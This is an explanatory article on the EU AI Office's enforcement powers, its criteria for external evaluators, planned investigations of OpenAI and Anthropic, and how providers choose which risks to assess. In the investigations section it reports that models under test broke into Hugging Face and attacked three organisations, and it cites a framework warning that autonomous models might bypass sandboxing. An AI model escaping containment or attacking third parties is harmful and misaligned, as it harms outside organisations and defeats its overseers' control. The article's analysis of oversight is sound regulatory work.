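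Revisions can also weaken commitments. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it might show such teams unredacted versions of its publications. Stelling and colleagues point out that without a record of the reasons for a change, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards.

### What the AI Office can demand

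Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has had the power under the AI Act to require documents and information from companies, so it doesn't have to rely on what they choose to publish. It can also test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require a provider to change a model or withdraw it from the market. The European Commission can fine providers that break the substantive rules, give misleading answers or refuse access to a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

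The EU previously had to ask for access to models. According to The Next Web, it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies, and that the Commission reserves the right to interview company employees during investigations.

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, had found the office very cooperative until then. He says the requests were less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55 of the Act, which requires them to evaluate their models and to assess and mitigate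 systemic risks.

For risk identification, the most useful request would be for the candidate risks a provider considered and removed, with its reasons. A final list of four risks doesn't show whether the provider examined forty others or none.

The AI Office has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other firms' models. These could bring in information that a provider would not volunteer. An employee may know that a manager removed a risk from the list, and a bank using a model may notice a fault that never appears in the provider's own chatbot.

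Under Article 90 of the Act, the Scientific Panel of independent experts can also send the office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The office can then investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information from a provider. Because the Code directs signatories to take the panel's information into account, an alert is one way for outsiders to get a risk onto a company's list. Alerts work best for models already on the market, because the panel will rarely know enough about a model before release to suspect a risk.

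### Choosing the evaluators

In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal for judging whether outside evaluators are good enough, and in October it published its response to their comments. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* explains that the office wants to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the field in which the harm would occur, be skilled at evaluation, and be free of the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

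An evaluator's skill and independence can conflict. Someone who works inside a company for months, with access to its logs and unreleased models, can find problems that a visitor would miss, but they depend on the company for access and perhaps for income. Separate scores for skill and independence would at least show this conflict, and a provider could pair a well-informed evaluator with a more independent one. The proposal is not final, and the office says its views may change as the field develops.

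### The planned investigations

These powers may soon face their first serious test. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. They could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission has confirmed only that it sent both companies requests for information and is assessing the replies. It asked for details of last summer's breaches, in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's attacked three organisations, and asked whether the breaches had affected anyone based in the EU.

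The companies may have a legal defence because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers were already contesting the Act's reach in October. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the exemption applies, the EU can require a company to assess a model's dangers before release but may be unable to act when the testing itself causes harm.

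The companies' frameworks have a similar gap. OpenAI applies its governance framework to models it has released, and only "in some cases" to internal use. Google does its main capability assessment before a model's first external deployment, when the model may already have been running inside the company for months.

An investigation could show whether either company had foreseen this kind of incident. If neither had written a scenario in which an agent under test attacks a third party's computers, they failed to identify the risk and need to search more widely. If they had, the failure came later, in containment or monitoring.

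OpenAI's public *Preparedness Framework* warned in April 2025, 15 months before the company disclosed the Hugging Face breach, that a model with strong cyber skills and enough autonomy might bypass safeguards such as sandboxing. It said OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and mitigate other risks. OpenAI had therefore foreseen the escape, but the document did not mention a break-in at another company. OpenAI's internal scenarios may have gone further, and investigators could ask to see them.

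### Who should decide which risks count?

Providers have a strong case for identifying risks themselves, because they see unreleased models, internal logs and plans for new tools long before anyone else. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased Astra model. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, from tests run over the previous few days, so no regulator could have known as soon as it did.

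But a provider also has to spend money on every risk it adds to its list, while leaving one out costs nothing unless someone notices. Suppose a company with yearly sales of €20 billion leaves out a risk and estimates a 10% chance of the maximum fine, €600 million. The expected fine is €60 million, or about one day's sales. Delaying a major model by a month could easily cost more.

Competition also discourages companies from examining more risks than their rivals do. Anthropic applies similar reasoning to pauses, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would determine how fast the technology advances. Companies' internal checks are often too weak to counter this pressure. In SaferAI's assessment, seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit. OpenAI has a well-defined safety advisory group, but its leadership can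 make decisions without it.

Providers' inside knowledge is a good reason to let them propose risks, but a much weaker reason to let them remove risks without review, because removal also involves a judgement about how much harm other people should bear. The AI Office could routinely collect the removed risks and compare them across companies. If four providers kept a risk and a fifth dropped it, the office could ask the fifth to explain, without running any tests. In 2025 this would have revealed the disagreement between OpenAI and Google over manipulation. The office would still need the panel, whistleblowers and complaints from the public to find risks that every company leaves out.
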